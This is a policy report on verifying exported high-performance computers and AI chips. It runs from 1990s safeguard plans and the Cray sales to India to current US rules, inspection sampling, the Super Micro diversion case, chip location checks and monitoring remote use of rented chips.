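The exporter had to report possible violations to the bureau immediately, but it could lose the customer's business by doing so. The bureau could respond by suspending the license, stopping shipments of spare parts, or refusing further licenses. This threat gave the user a good reason to comply, because an expensive computer would not last without spare parts.

### What the government did with the plans

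In September 1998 GAO reported that the government made only limited efforts to monitor compliance with license conditions. Commerce read no logs, made no short-notice visits, and monitored no computers remotely. Its officials thought the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring the safeguard plans.

The government had therefore given up the main advantages of a plan over an ordinary visit. Two years of records could prove a violation only if somebody read them. Buyers still had reason to keep logs, since an official might ask for them, but a buyer who learned how rarely anybody asked would have had little to fear from an incomplete log.

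There is a case for Commerce's approach. The exporter knew the machine, often had engineers visiting it, and could lose its export privileges, while officials without computer training would have learned little from the logs. But the approach depended on exporters knowing their customers, and some had recorded only a reseller. One company did better by contractually requiring its resellers to obtain end-use statements from the final users. Another reported a single intermediary, although its officials said it sold through several. Most of these sales were unlicensed, and a license with a plan would at least have produced a named end user and a signature. Still, companies with such poor records were unlikely to monitor carefully.

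GAO did not report how many plans were in force, how often exporters checked them, or whether any log had exposed a violation. Without that information, nobody can say how well the plans would have worked if officials had enforced them.

Plans also covered few computers because they were license conditions, and GAO found that almost 96 percent of HPC exports in the two years to 1998 had needed no license. Most of those exports went to allied countries, but civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries also needed no license for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and therefore signed no plan. The Cox Committee's summary of the 1996 policy mentions additional safeguards at the site as a possibility above 10,000 MTOPS.

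### The Cray at India's weather centre

The best-documented attempt to put outside security on an exported computer predates the 1996 list. In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but Washington worried about weapons work and leaks to the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that India had objected to American operators and surprise inspections as violations of its sovereignty. The terms of the tentative agreement that month were secret, but the United States was widely believed to have dropped both demands.

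According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the two governments signed agreements in October 1987, after India settled for a less sophisticated machine than the two-processor model it had first requested. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) says its one-processor Cray X-MP was dedicated on March 25, 1989.

American security seems to have come with the computer. Martin and Raghuram wrote in *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 Indian magazine report, that the machine had been "under direct us security till 1994". They did not say who the guards were or whether they could read the logs and programs. If the 1986 accounts were right, Americans may have controlled access to the computer without operating it.

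There is one report of the controls stopping someone. Stuart Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993) describes Indian press articles from May 1992 that complained "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers off the weather computer. The engineers wanted it for urgent calculations on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials cited the episode as proof that the safeguards worked.

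Cray had an interest in saying so, because it had just lost another Indian sale in a dispute over safeguards. But the Indian newspapers were complaining about the controls, which makes the story more believable. The story shows that the controls could stop people who openly asked to do weapons work on a weather computer. A forecaster with a valid account who ran a colleague's missile calculation would have been much harder to stop. The weather centre was also an easy case, because it had one main purpose and few users.

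### When the buyer refuses

Strict safeguards could prevent a sale, as the second Indian case shows. Cray had built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Auerbach reports that American officials argued for two years about how to prevent anyone from diverting its computing power to nuclear weapons or missiles. India withdrew in December 1992. By the following March, Cray was using the machine to test replacement parts at its Wisconsin factory.

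Meanwhile India had developed its own computer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. It could use the Param in its nuclear program without any American conditions. Cray's officials blamed Washington for creating a competitor, while Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project argued that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He had a point about delay and quality, since Indian users had to adapt their own programs to the Param. But the outcome was worse for verification, because the United States had no right to see the Param's logs, interview its users or enter the building.

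A buyer could also be unable to accept monitoring. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that experts from five federal agencies voted in October 1995 against selling a 2,625-MTOPS Cray to Israel's Ministry of Defense, because it was going to a secret site. Officials later approved the sale. A Cray official said the computer would encode and decode secret messages. An intelligence service could hardly let foreigners inspect the programs and data for such work, so the United States had to decide whether it trusted Israel with the computer.

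### The plan in today's rules

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the separate section on HPCs from its regulations, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) announced. The bureau moved the requirement for a safeguard plan to its instructions for license applications, where it remained in August 2026. The Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* requires an application to send an HPC to a Tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, to include a plan signed by the end user. The same applies to parts that would upgrade a computer already there.

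The next two paragraphs of the supplement cover AI chips and the computers that contain them. Applicants must submit a purchase order and state the total computing performance of the chips they want to export. Neither paragraph mentions a safeguard plan.

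## What can a visit establish about who holds exported AI chips?

A visit can show that a given set of AI chips is in a given building on the day of the visit, if the inspector chooses which chips to check and can tell that they are real. It shows less about where the rest of a shipment went, and very little about who ultimately owns the shipment. Claims about identity, location and configuration mean the same as they did for the HPCs of the 1990s, but inspectors usually had to find only one cabinet in those cases, whereas a buyer of AI chips may have thousands of removable modules.

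### From one cabinet to thousands of modules

An AI chip typically arrives as a module, a circuit board carrying the chip and its memory, inside a server. A common server design holds eight modules, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. An inspector can read the serial number on a server's case while walking past. Each module also has a serial number, but it is inside the closed server, often under a metal block that cools the chip. To read it, someone has to shut the server down, pull it out of the rack and take it apart, which stops all eight chips.

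A matching number on the case does not show that all eight modules are still in the server. The same was true of HPC cabinets, but it matters more for AI servers because the modules account for most of a server's value and will work in another server of the same design.

An operator can use software to list the modules in a running server without shutting it down. Nvidia, the American company whose chips figure in most of the recent smuggling cases, has a service that does this for a whole data center. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server streams data about the graphics processors (GPUs) to a central system, which keeps an inventory and checks their condition. An inspector who sees only a list on the operator's screen still has to trust the operator, unless the chips can authenticate themselves.

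Checking configuration is now simpler in one respect, because US rules control AI chips by the performance of each chip. An inspector needs only the chip's model and doesn't have to calculate a rating, as in the 1990s. The holder's total computing power still depends on the number of chips.

| Claim | One HPC in the 1990s | A data center with 10,000 AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One serial number on one cabinet | 1,250 numbers on the servers and 10,000 more inside them |
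| Location | Is the cabinet at the address? | Are all the modules at the address at the same time? |
| Configuration | Count the processors and calculate a rating | Identify the model and count the chips |

Checking every chip by hand would take too long. If opening a server, reading eight labels and closing it again takes half an hour, 1,250 servers would take one person 625 hours, or almost sixteen working weeks. The operator would also lose the use of every chip for half an hour. Inspectors therefore have to check a sample.

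### How many chips to check

Suppose the exporter's list has 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. The inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of being present, so the chance that 30 picks are all present is about 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. That leaves only about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. With 300 picks, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

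| Chips checked | 10 of 10,000 missing | 100 missing | 1,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of chips an inspector must check depends mainly on the fraction missing and hardly at all on the size of the data center. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips were missing, an inspector who checked 300 at random would find a gap about 95 percent of the time. Detecting the loss of a smaller fraction takes many more checks. To have the same chance of noticing that 10 chips are gone from 10,000, the inspector would have to check about 2,600.

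These figures depend on how the inspector draws the sample. A missing chip can turn up as a gap only if the inspector starts from the exporter's or manufacturer's list and asks for each chosen number. If the inspector starts on the data center floor and looks up whatever is there, every chip will be on the list and the 100 missing ones can never come up. (That second method is good for finding chips that nobody declared.)

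It also matters whether the inspector picks individual chips or whole servers. Opening 38 servers gives access to 304 chips, about as many as the sample of 300, but the chance of finding a problem depends on how the chips were removed. If one chip is missing from each of 100 servers, the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of opening one of those servers. If about a hundred chips were taken away in 13 complete servers, the chance of picking one of the 13 is only about a third. Missing servers should leave visible gaps in the racks, so a walk around the building would help unless something had been put in their place.

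An owner with two data centers could also show some of the same chips at both if the visits were a week apart. Inspecting both sites on the same day would prevent this, and comparing complete lists of serial numbers from each site would reveal any chips shown twice.

Some modules may be missing because they failed and the operator sent them back for repair or replacement. To distinguish this from diversion, the inspector needs records of what left the building and why.

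### What approved data centers agree to

The US government has written terms under which a data center company would have to keep such records. A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign or American company that BIS has vetted in advance so that it can receive certain goods abroad without a separate license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which date from January 2025, require such a company to:

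- report every February 1 and August 1 how many controlled chips, of which types, it has bought, transferred and installed at each facility
- account in those reports for chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale
- take an inventory when a shipment arrives, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days
- keep its records for five years and hand them over on request, including during an end-use check
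- cooperate with BIS audits of its records and facilities
- have an accredited outside assessor attest every year that its security meets a set of federal standards

The half-yearly reports would make a visit much more useful. Suppose a company reports 10,000 chips in February, then receives 2,000, scraps 150 and moves 50 elsewhere. Its August report should list 11,800, and an inspector can sample from that list. A dishonest company could report missing chips as scrapped, but the guidelines also ask for verifiable disposal procedures, so the inspector could pick some of the 150 and ask for proof that they were scrapped.

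The count also matters legally, because the guidelines bar some approved companies from placing more than 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. Nobody can check compliance by visiting a single building, since the percentage depends on all the computing power the company owns worldwide.

The terms don't set how often BIS must audit a facility, how much notice it must give or how many chips it must check. The outside assessor attests to security, such as guards and access controls, but doesn't have to certify the chip count. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the wider rule that introduced these guidelines and would not enforce it in the meantime, though the text was still in the regulations in August 2026. The terms are therefore best read as a plan for on-site review, not as evidence that such reviews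 happen.

### How often inspectors go

BIS now rates a check "favorable" if the end user is using the item in full compliance with the license and the regulations, and "unfavorable" if something indicates a violation. A third rating, "unverified", covers checks that the officer could not complete, for example because the end user would not cooperate or the officer could not find the item. These definitions come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). The third rating addresses GAO's old complaint that officials rated checks favorable without seeing the goods. But an officer usually cannot establish "full compliance" by looking at a machine.

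The June audit dealt with China and Hong Kong and counted how many exports BIS selected for a check after delivery:

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Selected for a check | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

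The table covers goods of every kind, most of them probably harmless, and doesn't show how many exported AI chips BIS has checked. Comparing these rates with the 27 percent of HPCs that officials checked in the first year of mandatory visits would be unfair, because a law required them to check every one of those machines. The table does show that BIS officers make only 174 visits a year in all of China and Hong Kong, or about one every two days.

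The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks in those five years were still open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Those 23 covered goods worth about $1.75 million in total, so none can have involved a large order of AI servers. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

Because the cases were left open, BIS had not added Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to its watch list for 13 of the 76 checks, and for five it had not started the preliminary investigation that its own guidance called for. In those cases, the visits may have worked without changing anything. BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only from the audit, since the case system cannot send reminders and supervisors had to look through the records one at a time. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, which would make supervisors follow each check until it closes.

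The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's earlier *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) looked at checks related to Russia and Belarus and describes how a check works. A specialist in export compliance searches shipping records for risky transactions, proposes a check, and then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit with the US embassy, gathers evidence on site and recommends a rating, which a supervisor has to approve.

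Officers made 676 such checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, rating 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. About one check in seven was inconclusive, though an officer who cannot find a company or gain entry has often learned something important about it.

The specialists didn't choose shipments randomly or even consistently, so favorable results are weaker evidence about the shipments they didn't check. They searched millions of lines of data by hand. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months and another went back as far as five years, and most of those interviewed didn't know about or didn't use the bureau's own targeting guide. There are good reasons to concentrate on risky shipments, but then someone has to record why each one seemed risky, and the specialists didn't.

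Advance notice of a visit matters most for AI chips, because a company that knows the date has time to fetch chips from elsewhere or put something else in their place.

### Replica servers and moved labels

Federal prosecutors allege that this happened in the largest recent case. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The indictment alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repackaged the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

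The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, after the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the relabeling. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this second staging to December 2025 and reports that the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

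Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. The manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Super Micro Computer, the manufacturer, is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say whether the replicas convinced the Commerce officer.

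A buyer who resold a high-performance computer had little reason to forge its serial number, but some buyers can reasonably be expected to do so when AI servers worth billions of dollars are involved. If the allegations are right, a matching serial number shows only that the label is in the building.

A bigger sample doesn't solve this. In the example of 100 missing chips among 10,000, suppose replicas with the right labels replace the missing chips, and an inspector recognises one replica in ten. Then 300 checks find the problem only about 26 percent of the time, no better than 30 checks would if the labels could be trusted. If the inspector never recognises a replica, no number of checks will help. If nearly the whole stock is fake, as prosecutors allege, the inspector learns little more from checking 300 identical replicas than from checking the first.

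An inspector could check for non-working replicas by picking servers at random and asking the operator to run them. A replica cannot start up, run a calculation or report the identities built into its chips. This test is easy enough in a working data center but awkward in a warehouse, where the servers are in boxes and there may not be enough power or cooling to run them. A warehouse full of expensive, uninstalled servers is itself a reason to ask questions, because the owner loses money every day they sit unused.

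Visits can still be useful despite this case. Assembling thousands of replicas costs money and takes many people, and the preparations can leave evidence, as the camera recordings did here. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that a check can be worth having even if it can be evaded, so long as it makes evasion more expensive. That seems right, but the added expense has to be large compared with the profit. In this case, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

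Someone can also deceive an inspector about who holds the chips without tampering with a label. In a second case, the Justice Department alleges that three people named companies in Thailand in the paperwork as the buyers of servers that were really going to China. A visit to the named company would probably have uncovered the alleged fraud, but only if BIS had picked that shipment.

Serial numbers are more useful after somebody finds a diverted server, when they can help trace it back to the company that was supposed to have it. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg journalists found servers with Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, in a data center in Shanghai. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia (the source does not name the customer).

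Evidence of ownership comes largely from documents. Avellar recommends that exporters screen buyers by searching corporate filings for links to restricted companies, but notes that this works only before the sale and cannot monitor the buyer afterwards. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. This gives the government a named end user to investigate before the chips leave, but the conspirators in both cases allegedly supplied a plausible name.

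### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Since visits are scarce and open to staging, several proposals have the chip help to establish where it is. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place, called a landmark. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond between question and answer allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. (Radio links are faster than fiber, so a careful verifier would allow for half as much distance again.)

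A quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because no operator can make a signal travel faster. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since a roundabout network connection in Malaysia could cause the same delay as a long cable to China.

The method works only if the reply comes from the chip itself. Otherwise a computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. The usual solution is attestation, in which a chip signs a fresh random number with a secret key built into it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this particular chip produced the signature, and moving a sticker would not change the result.

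Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, relaying a Reuters report, describes an Nvidia tool that combines these two kinds of evidence to estimate which country a chip is running in. According to PC Guide, the tool is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address. That could distinguish Malaysia from China, but it could not show that a chip was in the building named on the license. An inspector still has to check that in person.

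When Nvidia introduced the service now called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it said that use was optional and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery. Nvidia says that customers will be able to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits," according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* (2026).

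A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a distributor with a branch in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval, but he worried that new licensing rules would slow down honest buyers.

There are several limits to what the tool can show:

- The TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) article explains that cryptographic attestation is available only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper chips can run the software but cannot prove their identity in this way. Two of the three chips named in the Super Micro indictment, the H100 and H200, are Hopper chips.
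- Nvidia had not announced a timetable or explained how the geographic check would work during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) notes that it had not disclosed any penalties either.
- The software runs on servers that the customer controls, so a smuggler can simply leave it off. The silence is informative only if someone has a list of the chips that ought to be reporting and follows up on the ones that aren't.
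- A boxed chip sends no reply. Avellar counts shipping and warehousing as the weak point of location checks, and the replicas in the Super Micro case were in warehouses.

Avellar therefore proposes using the methods in layers. Delay measurements would cover many chips cheaply, and inspectors would follow up on anomalies by video or in person. Video costs less than a visit, but a company could stage it more easily, perhaps with AI-generated images. Avellar also suggests that BIS accredit independent auditors to do some of this work, because BIS's budget is small compared with the number of controlled goods. No such accreditation system exists yet.

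Like a visit, a location check does not reveal who is using a chip over a network, even if it pinpoints the chip exactly.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some form of location check compulsory. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, about a week after the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls the approach light regulation because the approved version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. That version also let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the law that would harm American competitiveness.

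*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gave the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has diverted a chip. Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination would count, as would location signals from the chip. Commerce could therefore meet the requirement with visits of the kind described above, and how much they established would depend on the sample, the notice given and the test for replicas.

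Supporters see the Chip Security Act as a response to smuggling that has already happened. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, as arguing that China is trying to get around export controls and relies heavily on American technology for its AI. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. This could matter as much as the tracking, since Sun Microsystems knew about its Egyptian sale and did not report it.

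The industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Two weeks later, however, the company decided to require foreign neoclouds to use its own location tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for newer chips that are switched on and connected.

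Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill is too weak because "periodic" audits need not be random or made at short notice, so a company could move evidence before the auditors arrived. This is a good objection, because every figure in the sampling table assumes that nobody rearranges the chips for the visit. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, although Commerce could act sooner.

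By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026), cites people familiar with the talks who said the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. The version included there would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

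## What would it take to verify how AI accelerators are used?

Verification would take a record, made at the time, of who used the chips and what they ran, and a way to link that record to particular chips. An inspector can check the link during a visit, but the record has to come from the data center's operator, instruments left in the building, or the chips themselves. US rules began calling for detailed information about use in 2026. Most of the technical methods that could provide it have been tried only on small models or exist only as designs.

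### What the January 2026 rule asks about use

In January 2026 the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain AI chips going to China and Macau, and began to judge applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. An exporter who wants this review must meet several conditions about use:

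- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes.
- No barred party, such as a military user, will get remote access.
- The exporter gives BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers.
- The exporter lists the intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
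- A buyer that rents out computing will not pass on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to an end user missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter signs the certifications, but most of the information in them has to come from the buyer. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by any method it thinks appropriate, which could include visits. The rule is stricter about the hardware. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample to confirm that the chips perform as the application states. There is no equivalent independent test of the conditions on use.

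Inspecting the chips can't show whether the condition on model weights was met, because a trained model is a file and copying it leaves the chips unchanged. An inspector could find every chip in place and every customer properly screened and still not know where the models had been copied.

### Is it legal to rent the chips remotely?

Chinese companies have also rented chips installed in other countries, which US export rules seemed to allow for years. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* traces this view back nearly twenty years. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers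 of AI chips as a result, and data centers there sold the computing to customers in China.

In May 2026 BIS tightened its guidance on buyers, making clear that exports to a Chinese-headquartered company need a license even if its data center is in Singapore (summarised in Mondaq, 2026). The guidance still left open the case of a Chinese company that only rents chips.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, deals with that case. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if the sender knows that the data center gives, or will give, "significant" computing power to a covered company. Here, a covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

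"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips that covered companies can use. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 gives its rating of 15,832. The National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

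| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The rule also covers changes in use after delivery. If a data center starts serving covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, even though no chip has moved. Operators who were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.

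BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a license for chips exported on behalf of a covered company, including when that company would be the main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing. On this reading, a site with 100 chips, far below the new threshold, could need a license if a Chinese company rented 60 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

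In early December 2026, a data center outside the United States may rent chips to an ordinary Chinese company without a license if covered companies together stay within 12 million TPP and, on BIS's reading, none of them is the data center's main user. The rule doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States because their chips haven't been exported.

These rules may change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of them, since it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have granted such authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The November rule also abolished the scheme for preapproving foreign data centers, along with its half-yearly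 chip reports.

### Why a visit cannot settle it

Four GB300 racks are enough to cross the licensing threshold, so an operator with hundreds of racks in a hall can go from needing no license to needing one because a different customer has rented four of them. The racks look the same as before, and the customer may never come to the building.

Even a complete list of customers may not show whether a data center operator needs a license, because the answer can depend on a contract between two other companies. Suppose a data center rents 700 H100s to companies with Chinese parents. Their combined rating is about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the threshold. A firm from Singapore rents another 100. If that firm is training a model for its own use, the operator needs no license. If it is training the model for a Chinese company, its chips count too, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and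 the operator needs one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule extends to customers who train models for covered companies or provide models to them.

The rule also exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and someone must file a report with BIS. Legality therefore depends directly on what the chips are running, as it did for the weather computers of the 1990s. An inspector who saw a recommender running one afternoon would learn very little about whether the system was designed and used only for that.

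On-site checks can still contribute to an investigation, alongside interviews and records. Commerce Department agents and Singapore law enforcement carried out checks at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Officials, who suspect the company of diverting chips to China, also interviewed a Chinese businesswoman connected with the case and asked Nvidia for its records before the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

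### Customer checks by the operator

The operator of a data center knows its customers better than any inspector, since it signs their contracts and collects their payments. "Know your customer" checks therefore rely on the operator to establish who a customer is, who owns it, where its headquarters are and what business it is in. Avellar suggests comparing the use a customer declares with corporate records of its business. For example, a company registered as a clothing wholesaler should have to explain why it is renting 500 AI chips.

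The November rule makes chip sellers responsible for these checks as well. A seller must get enough information about the data center's screening to show BIS, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide it, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This is an improvement on the 1990s, when a reseller could withhold the final user's name and still get the next shipment.

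An inspector on site would do best to start from the accounts on the live system, pick some at random, ask for the customer file behind each one, and compare the name with the contract and the payments. Starting from the files would miss any account that had no file. This work requires no knowledge of chips, but someone has to connect the paperwork to the system that grants access.

BIS asks for "sufficient" information, which isn't a measurable standard for the accuracy of screening. To see why the error rate matters, suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 customers have concealed Chinese owners, and the checks find 18 of them but wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 980. The provider would flag 67 customers, 49 of them wrongly, and miss two. Those two could matter more than the other 18 if they were large.

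Checks made at sign-up also go out of date when a customer is sold or takes on a new client. The loss of confidentiality is moderate, because an inspector sees customers' names, owners and contracts, which a competitor would like to have, but none of their data or models.

Operators can also volunteer information. Two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026 that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary scheme would help when honest providers are unsure whether they may share what they have noticed.

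### Scheduler and usage logs

The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, normally logs which account had which chips and for how long. To apply the 12 million TPP threshold, an inspector adds up the ratings of the chips that covered companies could use at the same time, and the log contains most of the information needed. The logs that 1990s safeguard plans required went mostly unread, but software can now total millions of entries in seconds.

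The total chip-hours in the log are useful even if nobody trusts the job names. A data center with 2,000 chips has 1,440,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the log shows 1,100,000 hours of customer jobs and 300,000 hours of idle time and repairs, 40,000 hours are missing, the equivalent of about 56 chips running all month. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed logging server, but the inspector can ask the operator to account for it. The operator's invoices provide a second total, and customers who pay by the hour have reason to complain if it is wrong.

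Someone has to visit to confirm that the log describes the real machines. An inspector can pick a server in the hall, look up its chips in the log, and check that the listed job is running on them. Picking a log entry and looking for its rack would catch entries for machines that don't exist.

But many operators rent out whole servers and let the customer install its own scheduler. The operator's logs then show that a customer had 64 servers for three months, but not what jobs it ran. That may be all the inspector needs for the threshold, but for the recommender exemption the customer would have to hand over its own logs. Those would show how many experiments the company ran and how large they were, which is sensitive commercial information.

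### Power and network measurements

Instruments can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's logs. When thousands of chips train one model together, each chip works on its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results, and the cycle repeats. The chips draw much more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Esha Choukse and colleagues described these swings as a serious engineering problem for training runs on tens of thousands of chips.

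A cluster's power draw is steadier when it answers users' questions, which engineers call inference, than when it trains a model, because requests arrive at different times and the chips don't work in step. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Pratyush Patel and colleagues, compared the two kinds of cluster at Microsoft. Training clusters peaked at about 97 percent of the power set aside for them, and inference clusters at about 79 percent. Within two seconds, a training cluster's draw could change by 37.5 percent of the power set aside, compared with 9 percent for inference.

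These differences are large enough to be promising, but both papers were about managing electricity. Neither measured how accurately an outsider could identify an unlabelled job, which an inspector would need to know. The patterns also depend on the hardware and on how the operator manages power, so anyone using them would have to recalibrate when either changed.

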